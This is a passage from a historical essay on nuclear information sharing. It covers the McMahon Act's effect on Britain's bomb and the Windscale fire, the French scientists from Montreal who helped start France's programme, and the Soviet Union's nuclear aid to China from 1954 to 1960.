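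The delay formula limits how much earlier this saving would have made the test. The other components left Britain about two months before the plutonium was due. If the plutonium had been ready a year earlier and nothing else had changed, the test could have taken place only about two months earlier, because the rest of the bomb would not have been ready sooner. Penney's team could surely have worked faster to meet an earlier date, especially with American help, so the time saved depends on what the Americans would have shared.

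| American help after 1946 | Bomb ready earlier by |
|---|---|
| Weapon information but no plant information | 0–3 months |
| Plant information but no weapon information | 2–21 months, depending on how far Penney's team could speed up |
| Both | 6–21 months |

The top row is the fairest measure of the McMahon Act's effect, since the Americans were already refusing to share plant information before the Act became law. The small delay it shows comes mostly from plutonium metallurgy, where American help might have spared Windscale and Harwell some trouble in the spring of 1952. The bottom row measures the cutoff against the full cooperation Attlee thought he had been promised. A delay of about a year is a reasonable middle estimate.

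The order in which the components became ready is well established, and it makes a delay of many years hard to believe. The number of months is much less certain. Someone who thought Hanford's drawings would have saved the British a year of construction could reasonably estimate a delay of two and a half years.

The true figure could also be negative. Bevin and Attlee wanted a British bomb partly because they could not count on the Americans, so a Britain with full access might have felt less hurry, or might not have built its own bombs at all. In 1949 the British offered to stop producing bombs at home in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs stored in Britain under British control. That would have given Britain weapons well before 1952. The cutoff therefore delayed a government that only wanted to possess some bombs by longer than any of the figures in these rows,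 but it may not have delayed one that wanted to be able to make them.

Hinton took the cheerful view. Gowing records him as saying that the McMahon Act would make the British think for themselves.

### Duplicated spending and the Windscale fire

Hinton's organisation at Risley cost £72 million between 1946 and 1953. Research at Harwell cost just under £27 million, and Penney's weapons establishment just over £9.5 million. For comparison, Britain's defence budget in 1948 was £600 million. The weapons establishment accounted for about 9 percent of the three organisations' combined spending, so Britain, like the United States, spent far more on making fissile material than on designing the bomb.

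Britain would have had to pay for most of this even with a complete set of American drawings, because it still needed its own factories. The research at Harwell and Aldermaston was most likely to repeat American work. Together the two sites cost about a third of the total, but that overstates the duplication because Harwell also worked on civilian nuclear power. However, Risley paid for some mistakes that the Americans could have warned it about. The most lasting harm from the cutoff may have been the reactors Britain built.

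Operators at Windscale had to heat the reactors' graphite from time to time to release the energy that built up in it. They began heating the first reactor on 7 October 1957, and heated it again the next morning. By 10 October, as Hampshire recounts, temperatures were rising when they should have been falling. The operators turned on fans to cool the reactor, which fed air to a fire that had probably been burning for two days. They tried to blow the fire out, then to smother it with carbon dioxide, and then poured in water, although they feared an explosion. The fire went out after they shut off the fans. Filters at the top of the chimneys caught much of the radioactive material. Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and engineers had mocked them as his "follies". Britain never restarted either reactor.

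The clearest link between the American cutoff and the Windscale accident is the choice of air cooling. A water-cooled reactor at a remote site or a helium-cooled one would have had its own dangers, but neither would have had fans blowing air through hot uranium. Britain lacked the land for the first, and the McMahon Act ruled out the second. The lack of American experience is a weaker link. La radioactivité's *Windscale accident* attributes the accident to engineers and physicists of the time not understanding how graphite behaved after neutrons had struck it at fairly low temperatures. The accident happened during the sixteenth release of energy stored in the graphite, so earlier releases had worked without anyone fully understanding why.

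American secrecy gets little of the blame for the 1957 fire in this explanation. Zinn had told the British about the Wigner effect nine years earlier, and they had run these reactors for seven years. Hanford's reactors were water-cooled, so the Americans may not have had the answers for a large air-cooled one. The British also chose to keep running a design they knew was awkward, and the operators made the fire worse by turning up the fans. The cutoff helped put an air-cooled reactor at Windscale in 1950, but it explains much less about the fire itself.

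Penney led the inquiry, which reported on 26 October. The government published only a summary that November and kept the full text secret until January 1988. A journal later reprinted the full text as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* (2017). According to the encyclopedia article *Windscale fire*, one motive for the censorship was the fear of Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, that the accident would damage nuclear relations with the United States. He was about to ask the Americans to restore the cooperation that Britain had lost under Attlee.

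### Fuchs's arrest

Earlier British governments had also tried to restore cooperation with the United States. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years before the British expected, which gave the Americans a reason to reconsider. They offered to let Britain use American bombs if it ended its own programme. The British refused to depend on another country for such an important weapon, and proposed instead a full exchange of information, with American bombs under British control. American officials also considered bringing British scientists to work in the United States.

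Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950. He confessed to giving the Soviet Union information from Los Alamos on fission and hydrogen bombs. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, recalled in a passage Brown quotes that the talks went back to the beginning and into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. The scandals continued when Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950 and Maclean defected in 1951.

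The talks would probably have failed even without Fuchs's arrest. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg opposed the proposed exchange. Britain also had less to bargain with, because the Americans had got their uranium ore in 1948. The arrest made failure certain and the subject politically dangerous for years.

It did not take anything away from Britain's own programme except Fuchs. His calculations stayed at Harwell, and the weapon team carried on.

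### The hydrogen bomb and the 1958 agreement

Many in London hoped that a successful test would persuade the Americans to resume nuclear cooperation. Penney wrote in 1951 that making an atomic bomb was the test of a first-class power. Churchill, who returned to office that October, was at first unsure that Britain needed to produce its own bombs, and preferred to have "the art rather than the article". He went to Washington in January 1952 expecting to shame Truman's government into sharing, but came home with nothing. The Americans also turned down a British request to test in Nevada.

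The test of October 1952 changed very little. A month later the United States set off its first hydrogen bomb, a weapon that gets much of its energy from joining light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the kind Britain had tested. Britain had spent seven years catching up with the American weapons of 1945. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the McMahon Act was unfair to allies. Congress loosened the law in 1954, but Britain gained little in practice, partly because Strauss, now Eisenhower's atomic adviser, was less willing to share than Eisenhower was.

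Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Ministers wanted protection from the Soviet Union. They also wanted influence over the United States, because they worried that it might start a war in which Soviet bombs fell on British cities. Penney's establishment tested its first fully successful design on 8 November 1957.

By then the Americans had changed their minds. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force had agreed to share some of its target plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were coming into service. The Suez crisis, in which the United States opposed a British and French invasion of Egypt, stopped talks on sharing the plans until early 1957. Then on 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that their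 countries pool their efforts. The two leaders met in Washington later that month and issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, and Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration between the two countries' scientists. In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear weapons information.

The common view that Britain won this agreement by showing that it could build the weapons alone is partly right. The 1958 amendment allowed the closest exchanges only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, and only Britain had done so at the time. American defence officials had similarly said in 1949 that Britain would have to produce a considerable number of weapons to be an equal partner. Secrecy also became less useful once Britain's programme worked, because the Americans could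 no longer keep Britain from having the bomb.

The dates fit less well with the stronger claim that ability was enough. Britain waited more than five years after its first test. Eisenhower made his promise about two weeks before the November hydrogen bomb test, so that test cannot have caused it, although earlier British tests in the spring and summer may have helped. Sputnik shook American confidence in October 1957. The Soviet lead in rockets made allies and their scientists look more valuable, and Macmillan, who had known Eisenhower since the war, moved quickly. Britain's weapons programme probably made the resulting agreement much broader, but without Sputnik Britain might have gone on waiting even with a hydrogen bomb of its own.

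The new partnership also reduced some of the independent capability that the cutoff had forced Britain to build. British weapons after 1958 followed American designs, and Britain later bought American submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, argues that the agreement was so unequal that it ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. That goes too far for the warheads, which Britain continued to make itself, but it is closer to the truth for the missiles, because Britain came to rely on an American supplier that could refuse to sell it more.

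## French scientists from Montreal and the French bomb, 1942–1960

In 1958, while Macmillan was winning back American cooperation for Britain, France was starting up a plutonium plant without it. Five French scientists had worked in the British part of the wartime project, at a laboratory in Montreal, although the French state was never a partner. Four of them went home between 1944 and 1946 to help start a French programme. The Americans tried hard to stop them from passing on what they knew.

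### A laboratory near Chicago

In 1939 the physicist Frédéric Joliot led one of the world's best uranium research groups, at the Collège de France in Paris. His team filed patents on nuclear energy, and France bought the world's stock of heavy water, 186 kilograms in 26 cans. When France fell in June 1940, Joliot stayed, but two of his colleagues, the Austrian-born Hans Halban and the Russian-born Lew Kowarski, took the cans to England and continued their experiments at Cambridge as part of Tube Alloys.

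Britain moved most of the Cambridge group to Montreal at the end of 1942. According to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021), the British feared a German invasion and first asked the United States to take the scientists, but the Americans refused because they worried about spies. Delime's Strasbourg doctoral thesis, *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (2022), adds that Montreal was chosen because it was close to Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team was building the first reactor, and to supplies of uranium and heavy water. Another reason it gives is that the move separated Halban from Kowarski, who stayed in Cambridge because the two men could no longer work together.

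The laboratory gained little at first from being near Chicago. The Americans cut back the exchange in January 1943, within weeks of the move, and then decided to build their own heavy-water reactor. The laboratory had no definite task until April 1944, when John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director and work began in earnest on NRX, a large heavy-water reactor for a site at Chalk River, Ontario. The laboratory's job was to produce fissile material and study nuclear power, not to design bombs.

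### What the five learned

Halban had the broadest knowledge of the reactor work because he had run the laboratory. Pierre Auger, an expert on cosmic rays, headed its physics division but left for London in May 1944 and missed the planning of the Canadian reactors. Jules Guéron was a chemist whom General Charles de Gaulle's Free French movement had lent to the British at Cambridge.

Kowarski learned how to build a reactor. He reached Montreal in the summer of 1944, and Cockcroft put him in charge of ZEEP, a trial reactor. Its output of about one watt required no cooling, so the team could use it to find the best arrangement of fuel before finishing NRX. That September he spent two days near Chicago with Walter Zinn, the physicist who later warned the British about the Wigner effect, and Zinn took him through the American heavy-water reactor in detail. Groves, visiting Chalk River, asked Kowarski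 whether he was the man building "this damn fool unnecessary experimental reactor". ZEEP started up on 5 September 1945, eleven months after Kowarski submitted his proposal, and was the first reactor outside the United States.

Bertrand Goldschmidt had trained at the Radium Institute in Paris and lost his post there under the Vichy government's laws against Jews. He learned plutonium chemistry in the summer of 1942, during three months in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, whose chemists were working out how to separate the element. Two years later, most of what the Montreal scientists knew about plutonium came from that stay, and the rest came from experiments on four micrograms he had taken from Chicago without permission.

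Delime argues that Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission in New York, arranged Goldschmidt's place in Chicago and a stay of several months there for Auger. *Thèse : Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, Theatrum Belli's summary of Delime's thesis, presents this as one of its revisions to earlier histories, which treated Goldschmidt's stay as a happy accident. If Delime is right, the Free French were deliberately gathering American know-how two years before Groves began to worry about it.

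In the spring of 1944 Groves refused to tell Montreal anything about plutonium. Cockcroft did not want to stay in Canada on those terms. On 8 June the two sides settled on a compromise, under which the Americans would send a few used uranium rods from Oak Ridge and the Montreal chemists would have to work out the rest for themselves. Goldschmidt's team extracted six milligrams of plutonium from three rods, tested about 200 solvents, and had a working separation process within a year. (The larger sample that Montreal got from a Hanford rod may have been a later batch.)

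The embargo therefore gave Goldschmidt more practice than American reports would have. He did not think his process suited a full-size plant. Guéron called it a "false discovery" because it worked only through a side reaction, and the Canadians later replaced it with the American process. Still, the British built their Windscale plant on the Montreal work, so the general approach was sound.

### The quarrel over going home

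In 1942 Britain had signed contracts with Halban and Kowarski that exchanged patent rights with France's national research organisation, and Anderson understood them to mean that Britain would eventually share the science behind the patents. A year later the Quebec Agreement barred Britain from sharing atomic information with third parties without American consent. Delime finds that nobody in London seems to have noticed that this conflicted with Britain's commitments to the Free French. Nobody had told the Americans about the rights promised to France when Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, wrote in October 1944 that they knew about the contracts and had raised no objection. Guéron and Goldschmidt had newer contracts that allowed them to visit France.

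Groves objected mainly because of Joliot. He was convinced that Joliot had collaborated with the Germans, and he expected anything said in Paris to reach Moscow because Joliot was now openly a Communist.

The most important secret had already reached the French. In July 1944 Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt agreed to break their oath of secrecy and warn de Gaulle, who was about to visit Canada. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* credits Auger with the warning, but by Delime's account Auger had already left for London, and Guéron spoke to de Gaulle alone for three minutes in Ottawa on 11 July. Guéron told him that the Americans would have a uranium weapon of extraordinary power within a year, and that France should restart its research as soon as it could.

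Three months later Guéron went to Paris on leave, and Groves sent an agent to follow him. Chadwick later assured Guéron that the Americans were satisfied with his conduct. Guéron asked how they could be satisfied, since he had visited his brother in the building where the French cabinet was meeting and could have told the ministers everything.

Halban's visit in November caused a much bigger row. He and Akers drew up a list of what he could tell Joliot, and Anderson approved it the same day. Halban could say that reactors using heavy water and graphite had worked, and that they produced a new element that could be separated and would sustain a chain reaction. He was not to mention Los Alamos or say how far enrichment had got. Halban saw Joliot almost every day for ten days and later admitted going beyond the list on a few practical matters, such as corrosion and shielding. John Winant, the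 American ambassador in London, had approved the trip without waiting for an answer from Washington, and Groves found out too late to stop it.

Delime tells this episode more fully than earlier historians could, partly because he had Halban's wartime diary. Halban died in 1964, before the main series of recorded interviews with nuclear scientists began, and the best-known recollections come from Kowarski and Guéron, who both disliked him. The diary shows that he went to Paris on British orders, to persuade Joliot not to press France's claims for the time being, though it doesn't make him look much more careful.

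A memorandum prepared for Groves in January 1945 warned that sending the French scientists home at once would give Joliot the use of everything they knew, but letting them stay would allow them to learn more. It conceded that they probably already knew more than the United States planned to publish after using the bomb. Groves recommended that if Joliot refused the allies' terms, Canada should confine all four scientists still there and let them communicate with nobody. He called this "the only way to preserve security".

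He was probably right about that. The British and Americans could stop teaching these men at any time, but only locking them up would keep them from passing on what they had already learned. Anderson drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He told the Americans in October 1944 that the French could not be treated as prisoners and that their information would reach Joliot sooner or later.

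Chadwick and the British representative on the Combined Policy Committee doubted that confinement would be legal. The committee settled instead on a vague promise to discuss France's commercial claims after the war. When Anderson met Joliot in February 1945, Joliot made no immediate demands, so Anderson did not mention the promise. But Joliot said that France would turn to the Soviet Union if the allies shut it out. Anderson and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, then proposed a nuclear partnership with France, but Churchill refused.

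Only Halban lost his job, leaving the laboratory on 1 April 1945 and agreeing to remain in North America until at least the end of the year. Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt kept working, and Kowarski even went back that month to study the controls of the American reactor. After the war, the discovery of Nunn May's spying strengthened the Americans' wish for them to leave, and all three had left by early 1946. A former chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, interviewed in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, recalled that Britain had great difficulty honouring its agreements with the French and found this embarrassing.

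### Paper, samples and memory

Documents were the easiest thing to control. When Halban left, he and Kowarski gave the British High Commissioner in Ottawa nine envelopes containing the documents they had brought out of France in 1940, so the restrictions covered even work that was originally French. Yet Kowarski kept copies of nearly all the reports from his Cambridge years. Delime found them in Kowarski's private papers after the British National Archives had refused to release the official set. The copies suggest that the controls on documents were imperfect, although Kowarski may not have had them with him in 1946.

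The samples hardly mattered. France got back some of the heavy water that had gone to England in 1940, but its first reactor needed five tonnes. Theatrum Belli says 12 litres were returned in 1948, while Delime dates the return to 1946. Even the whole original stock would have been less than 4 percent of what the reactor needed.

The scientists' memories were far more valuable. Kowarski had designed a heavy-water reactor and got it running. Goldschmidt could separate plutonium and knew which solvents had failed. The scientists also knew some details of the American reactors, including those at Hanford. Kowarski recalls in Atomic Archive that they knew the Americans had secret sites in the south, southwest and northwest, and that Robert Oppenheimer was at the southwestern site, Los Alamos.

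No French scientist had worked at Los Alamos. Goldschmidt, the only one to join the Manhattan Project in the United States, had worked on chemistry in Chicago. France therefore had a plutonium chemist but nobody who had seen a bomb, roughly the reverse of Britain's position in 1946.

### The first reactor and the first plutonium

In May 1945, Joliot and Auger asked de Gaulle to consider a national research centre, and that October his government created the French atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). Joliot led its scientific work, Guéron and Goldschmidt ran its chemistry, and Kowarski took charge of building reactors. Guéron later became the first director of the CEA's large research centre at Saclay, near Paris, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Jules Guéron*. Auger became the head of higher education in France. Halban, whose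 former colleagues had told Joliot that they would not work with him, went to Oxford.

The first French reactor, Zoé, started up on 15 December 1948 with Kowarski in charge. It was the most direct transfer of know-how from Canada to France, because Kowarski had built the same kind of reactor, ZEEP, in Canada a little over three years earlier. Both used heavy water and produced almost no power. France still had to make the fuel, find nearly all the heavy water and train a staff, during food rationing and frequent power cuts.

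Zoé owed a good deal to the Americans as well as to Joliot's prewar team. The choice of heavy water and the basic layout dated back to Paris in 1939. Delime argues that Zoé continued the team's prewar work, and complains that the CEA's own website dismissed it as improvised tinkering. But Joliot's team had never run a reactor, and Kowarski first saw one working in September 1944, when the Americans let him visit one near Chicago.

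In November 1949, Goldschmidt and three colleagues separated the first few milligrams of French plutonium from the Zoé reactor's fuel, according to doc.surf's *Bertrand Goldschmidt*. The reactor had started less than a year earlier. Goldschmidt had done much the same work in Montreal five years before, on a similar scale and with American fuel.

The former chairman of the British authority thought France never needed plutonium information from Britain because plutonium was Goldschmidt's subject. That is fair for laboratory work, but Zoé was far too small to supply a bomb. The scientists finished a pilot separation plant in 1954, and the CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1959) estimates that the plant had extracted about one gram of plutonium from Zoé's fuel by January 1955.

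### Marcoule and the test

In 1952 the government adopted a five-year plan to produce plutonium in quantity. Construction began in 1954 at Marcoule in the Rhône valley, and the three reactors there started up in January 1956, July 1958 and June 1959. All three used graphite and a gas coolant, so Kowarski's experience with heavy water no longer applied directly. The CIA compared the first reactor to one at Brookhaven, an American research laboratory. The French reactor ran below its intended power because fuel elements kept breaking.

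Montreal also contributed less to the separation plant at Marcoule than Goldschmidt's reputation suggests. The plant used a process of the American PUREX type. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bertrand Goldschmidt* states that he helped Seaborg develop PUREX in Chicago, but this is hard to reconcile with Delime's account. Goldschmidt had to find his own process in Montreal, and the Canadians replaced it with the American one once the American process became public. France probably also got the Marcoule process from open publications, though Goldschmidt's chemists were better prepared than most to use them.

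De Gaulle inaugurated the separation plant in July 1958. It did not work on a production scale until about January 1959, and its first plutonium was not clean enough for a bomb. Suitable material became available in the summer of 1959. By then France had spent several years developing the weapon itself at new centres such as Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It had asked the United States and Britain for help with design and testing but received little beyond unclassified information and test equipment. The CIA expected the first French bomb to be the product of an "almost completely native effort". France tested it near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960.

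| Step | What came from Montreal | What France added |
|---|---|---|
| Zoé, 1948 | Kowarski's practice in building ZEEP | Fuel, most of the heavy water, a trained staff |
| First plutonium, 1949 | Goldschmidt's separation chemistry | Used fuel from its own reactor |
| Pilot plant, 1954 | Experience with solvents | Engineering by the company Saint-Gobain |
| Marcoule reactors, 1956–59 | General reactor physics and a few facts about Hanford | Large gas-cooled reactors |
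| Marcoule separation plant, 1958–59 | Chemists who understood the problem | A full-size plant, using an American type of process |
| Bomb, 1960 | Nothing on weapon design | The design, the non-nuclear parts and the test site |

### How much time Montreal saved

The scientists' experience saved France the most time at the start. In November 1944 Joliot told Halban that France would need about five years to catch up with the British. Zoé started four years later, sixteen months after the first British reactor. Without Kowarski, the CEA would have had Joliot's pre-war knowledge and the official American history published in August 1945, but nobody who had built a reactor. Zoé would probably have started one to three years later. Goldschmidt's experience might have saved another year on the first plutonium.

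Much of this gain probably did not make the bomb arrive sooner. France had its first plutonium in late 1949 but did not adopt the Marcoule plan until 1952, so Zoé and the laboratory chemistry could have come two years later and still been ready for that plan. The Montreal veterans also helped by training people and avoiding mistakes at Marcoule, and a reasonable estimate is that they brought the test forward by zero to two years. The figure would be higher if the government approved Marcoule only because Zoé had succeeded. That is plausible, since a government with no working reactor would have been less likely to approve three large ones.

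France lost little time by having no one from Los Alamos. Plutonium was the bottleneck, as it had been in Britain, and the CIA judged in 1959 that the French had had enough time to develop or acquire the bomb's other parts. France tested its bomb about six months after suitable plutonium arrived, so a complete account of the American design could have brought the test forward by only part of that time. It might also have given France a better bomb or saved it money.

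The McMahon Act's ban covered every foreign nation, so it did not leave France better off than Britain. Theatrum Belli claims France was better off because it had never formally joined the project, but Britain had more people with wartime experience and some renewed American help from 1948, and it tested its bomb more than seven years before France did.

Most of that gap arose because France decided to produce plutonium later than Britain did. Britain decided in December 1945 and tested its first bomb just under seven years later. France decided in 1952 and took between seven and eight years. Once it had decided, France was nearly as fast as Britain, despite a weaker industry and no experience of bomb design.

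The decision to build a bomb came late because of politics as well as a lack of money. Joliot publicly opposed nuclear weapons, and the government removed him from the programme around 1950. According to the CIA, the government and most of the public strongly opposed a French bomb until about 1955, although some officers had been asking for one since 1954. The 1952 plan could still go ahead because plutonium also had civilian uses. The Suez crisis of November 1956, which left France feeling humiliated by its allies, apparently settled France's decision to build a weapon.

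After that, industrial production held France back. Goldschmidt had been separating plutonium in laboratories since 1942, and the CEA had run a pilot plant for four years, but the full-size plant still took about a year after its inauguration to produce material fit for a bomb. De Gaulle wanted a test as soon as possible when he returned to power in June 1958, but he had to wait twenty months.

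## What the Soviet Union gave China and withheld, 1954–1960

France had to build its programme on what a few returning scientists knew. In the same years, the Soviet Union designed factories for China, trained its engineers and promised it a sample atomic bomb. It then ended this help in steps between the autumn of 1958 and August 1960.

### From a research reactor to a bomb

In October 1954 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing, where Mao Zedong asked him for the secret of the atomic bomb and for help in making one. Roland Timerbaev, a retired Russian ambassador, describes the conversation in *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №8 1998*, an issue of the PIR Center's Russian journal on nuclear policy. Khrushchev refused, arguing that if Moscow gave China the bomb, Washington would give one to the West Germans, and that Soviet weapons already protected China. *Between Aid and Restriction*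 (Shen and Xia, 2012), the fullest account of the aid from Chinese and Russian archives, reports that he did offer a small research reactor.

Leading Soviet scientists were keener than Khrushchev to help China. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) describes two letters that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, signed with senior officials of the nuclear industry. In April 1954, they proposed sending China two particle accelerators and a reactor, with the uranium and heavy water to run it. They wanted to answer American support for nuclear research in Western Europe. They also hoped to learn from Chinese physicists who had trained in the West, since Soviet scientists had been isolated for years. The second letter mentioned China's uranium as another reason to cooperate.

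On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a nuclear weapons programme. Two days later Moscow announced that it would help China and several East European countries with peaceful nuclear research. Mao intended from the start to use this help for weapons. Over the next four years the two governments signed six agreements.

| Date | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|
| 20 January 1955 | To search for uranium in China together, with China selling its surplus to the Soviet Union |
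| 27 April 1955 | Soviet supply of a research reactor and a cyclotron, with training |
| 17 August 1956 | Soviet help in building a nuclear industry |
| 19 December 1956 | Chinese control of the uranium search, with continued Soviet help |
| 15 October 1957 | Soviet help with nuclear weapons and missiles, including a sample bomb and its documents |
| 29 September 1958 | Schedules and amounts of aid for individual projects |

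Shen and Xia write that before October 1957, the Soviets left nuclear weapons out of every document they gave the Chinese. This precaution achieved little, because a bomb project also needs uranium, a reactor and trained physicists. The Chinese had repeatedly told Soviet officials that they wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, but the officials had declined to respond.

The agreement of 15 October 1957 explicitly covered nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union promised to provide China with a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints, and to sell it the equipment for an enrichment plant. It also promised to supply the uranium compound needed to start the plant, help with missiles and design a test site.

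China caused some of the early delay itself. In August 1957 its foreign ministry asked Moscow to hold back equipment due under the 1956 agreement, because the government had not decided what to do once it could produce fissile material.

### Why Khrushchev agreed

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev gave China nuclear aid in return for Mao's political support. In 1954 he was still competing to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao on his side, so he offered help with peaceful nuclear work. In June 1957 he narrowly defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and at the start of July he sent a senior colleague, Anastas Mikoyan, to China to find out what Mao thought. Mao backed him. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's advanced weapons work, had asked the chief Soviet adviser in June for help with bombs and missiles and got no immediate answer. On 22 July the adviser told him that Moscow was willing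 to help.

The timing fits well, but there is little other evidence. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev himself made the decision in return for Mao's support, but they cite no document in which he says so. Soviet policy had also begun to soften before June. In March 1957 Moscow agreed to send two sample missiles and five missile teachers, and Shen and Xia link this agreement to China's help during the Polish and Hungarian crises of the previous autumn. The March agreement still looks like a reward for political support, but it makes the events of June less decisive.

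The historian Victor Gobarev gave a different explanation in 1999. As Shen and Xia summarise it, Khrushchev was the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution and shared the bomb with China because it was his most important ally. In this account, he stopped when he realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. But Khrushchev presumably believed in world revolution just as strongly in 1954, when he refused to share the bomb, so Gobarev's explanation doesn't show why Khrushchev changed his mind in 1957.

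Shen and Xia's account explains the spring of 1958 less well. Khrushchev had beaten his rivals by then and needed Mao less, yet on 24 April he wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai that his government would deal quickly with the promised bomb model. If he had given aid only in return for political support, he might have started to delay sooner. Mao's support probably explains when Khrushchev agreed to help with weapons, but something else had to happen before he regretted it.

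Khrushchev was also getting diplomatic support from China. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, in December 1957 China publicly supported a Soviet proposal to pause nuclear testing, while building its own bomb programme. By October 1960, after the aid had ended, China's foreign ministry was rejecting Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament.

### What arrived

The research reactor started up on 13 June 1958 at Tuoli, outside Beijing, and the Soviets formally handed it over that September along with the cyclotron. They had supervised the construction and fixed faults in the equipment. But according to *China's Nuclear Programme*, they never handed over the initial designs they had promised.

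Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, went to Beijing in May 1957 and stayed for two and a half years. He and his team wrote courses, supervised experiments and helped the Chinese separate a small amount of plutonium. A former head of the institute where he worked said it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left. The second figure almost certainly includes other staff, but the institute still grew quickly.

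Soviet specialists did the preliminary designs and the most important technical designs for the bomb factories, while the Chinese did the supporting design work and the construction. Ichikawa, drawing on Soviet recollections, writes that China received two kinds of enrichment equipment, a set of gaseous diffusion machines and an electromagnetic separator with 250 tons of magnets. The Soviets took the separator apart at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow and shipped it to China.

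In June 1958 three Soviet weapons specialists went to China for about six weeks to explain how an atomic bomb works. One of them, Evgeny Negin, recalled that they also toured factories, told the Chinese what they lacked and what to do first, and suggested how the factories could work together. He compared the proposed arrangement to the ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear industry. This advice was perhaps as valuable as the lectures, because a state building its first bomb has no experience of coordinating hundreds of factories to make one product.

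The Soviet Union was generous with missile aid, but the design it sent was old. Around the turn of 1958, two trains with 60 wagons brought R-2 missiles and their equipment. The R-2 was an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. But 103 Soviet specialists came to teach its use, at first one to one, and by late July they and their first pupils had trained 1,357 Chinese soldiers. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained scientist who led China's missile research, told the soldiers that the R-2 was a teaching tool and would save them from detours.

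Many Chinese also learned in the Soviet Union. The socialist countries set up a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956, and China paid a fifth of its costs. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese nuclear physicist, worked there for more than three years and became its deputy director. About 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design, either in China or in the Soviet Union.

Estimates of how many Soviet specialists went the other way differ widely, mainly because they count different people.

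| Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Soviet experts of every kind who went to China in the 1950s and 1960s |
| More than 1,000 | Specialists who worked in China's nuclear ministry, as a former deputy minister remembered |
| 640 | Specialists who helped the nuclear programme, according to Russian sources |
| 233 | Experts who helped design and build nuclear plants, from July 1955 to the end of 1959 |
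| 154 | Nuclear experts (111) and uranium geologists (43) whom Moscow sent in 1958 alone |

For the nuclear programme as a whole, 640 is probably the safest figure. The 233 could be a subset of the 640. The number above 1,000 is a recollection from more than 40 years later and may include short-term visitors or people working on other things.

Timerbaev cites Russian experts who believe that Soviet aid saved China at least 10 to 15 years, but he does not explain how they reached this figure. France took less than eight years from its decision to produce plutonium to its first bomb test, without any such help. China had much less industry than France, so a saving of ten years is possible, but 15 seems exaggerated out of patriotism. Shen and Xia make the more modest claim that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements.

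### How Moscow limited the aid

Khrushchev later said that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from the Chinese. Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration, and their evidence is convincing. A Soviet nuclear ministry official told the specialists leaving for China in 1958 to explain how to make a bomb. In practice, each could lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb design that he had worked on. Soviet leaders also rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design.

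The restriction on each lecturer did not protect the 1951 design very well, because Chinese scientists could combine the lectures, much as Penney's team had pooled its notes from Los Alamos. The refusal to discuss newer designs was more effective, because the Chinese had no other lecturer to ask. Negin and his co-author Yuri Smirnov wrote that the mission had done almost everything by the time it went home, though some mysteries remained for the Chinese.

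A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership found that Moscow had sent several other advisers to China as teachers without telling them what they could disclose. They feared punishment for revealing secrets, so they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Their silence probably lost Moscow some of the goodwill it wanted from the aid, without protecting anything it had decided to keep secret.

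Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev, a missile expert who went to China in 1959, could talk only about equipment that the Chinese already had, and had to call Moscow from the embassy when in doubt. He and Vorobyev once disagreed over whether he could lecture on anything beyond short-range missiles. Savel'ev asked the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who told him not to answer the Chinese questions at all.

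Sources disagree most about enrichment. Shen and Xia quote two Chinese scholars, Liu and Liu, who conclude that the Soviets withheld advanced technology for the gaseous diffusion plant, including the barrier, the filter that separates the uranium isotopes. Ichikawa disputes the general Chinese view that the aid was meagre, noting that China's own official history describes the main equipment of the Lanzhou enrichment plant as largely complete when the aid ended. Both could be right, because a supplier can deliver a machine but refuse to teach the customer how to make its most difficult part, leaving the customer dependent on the supplier for replacements.

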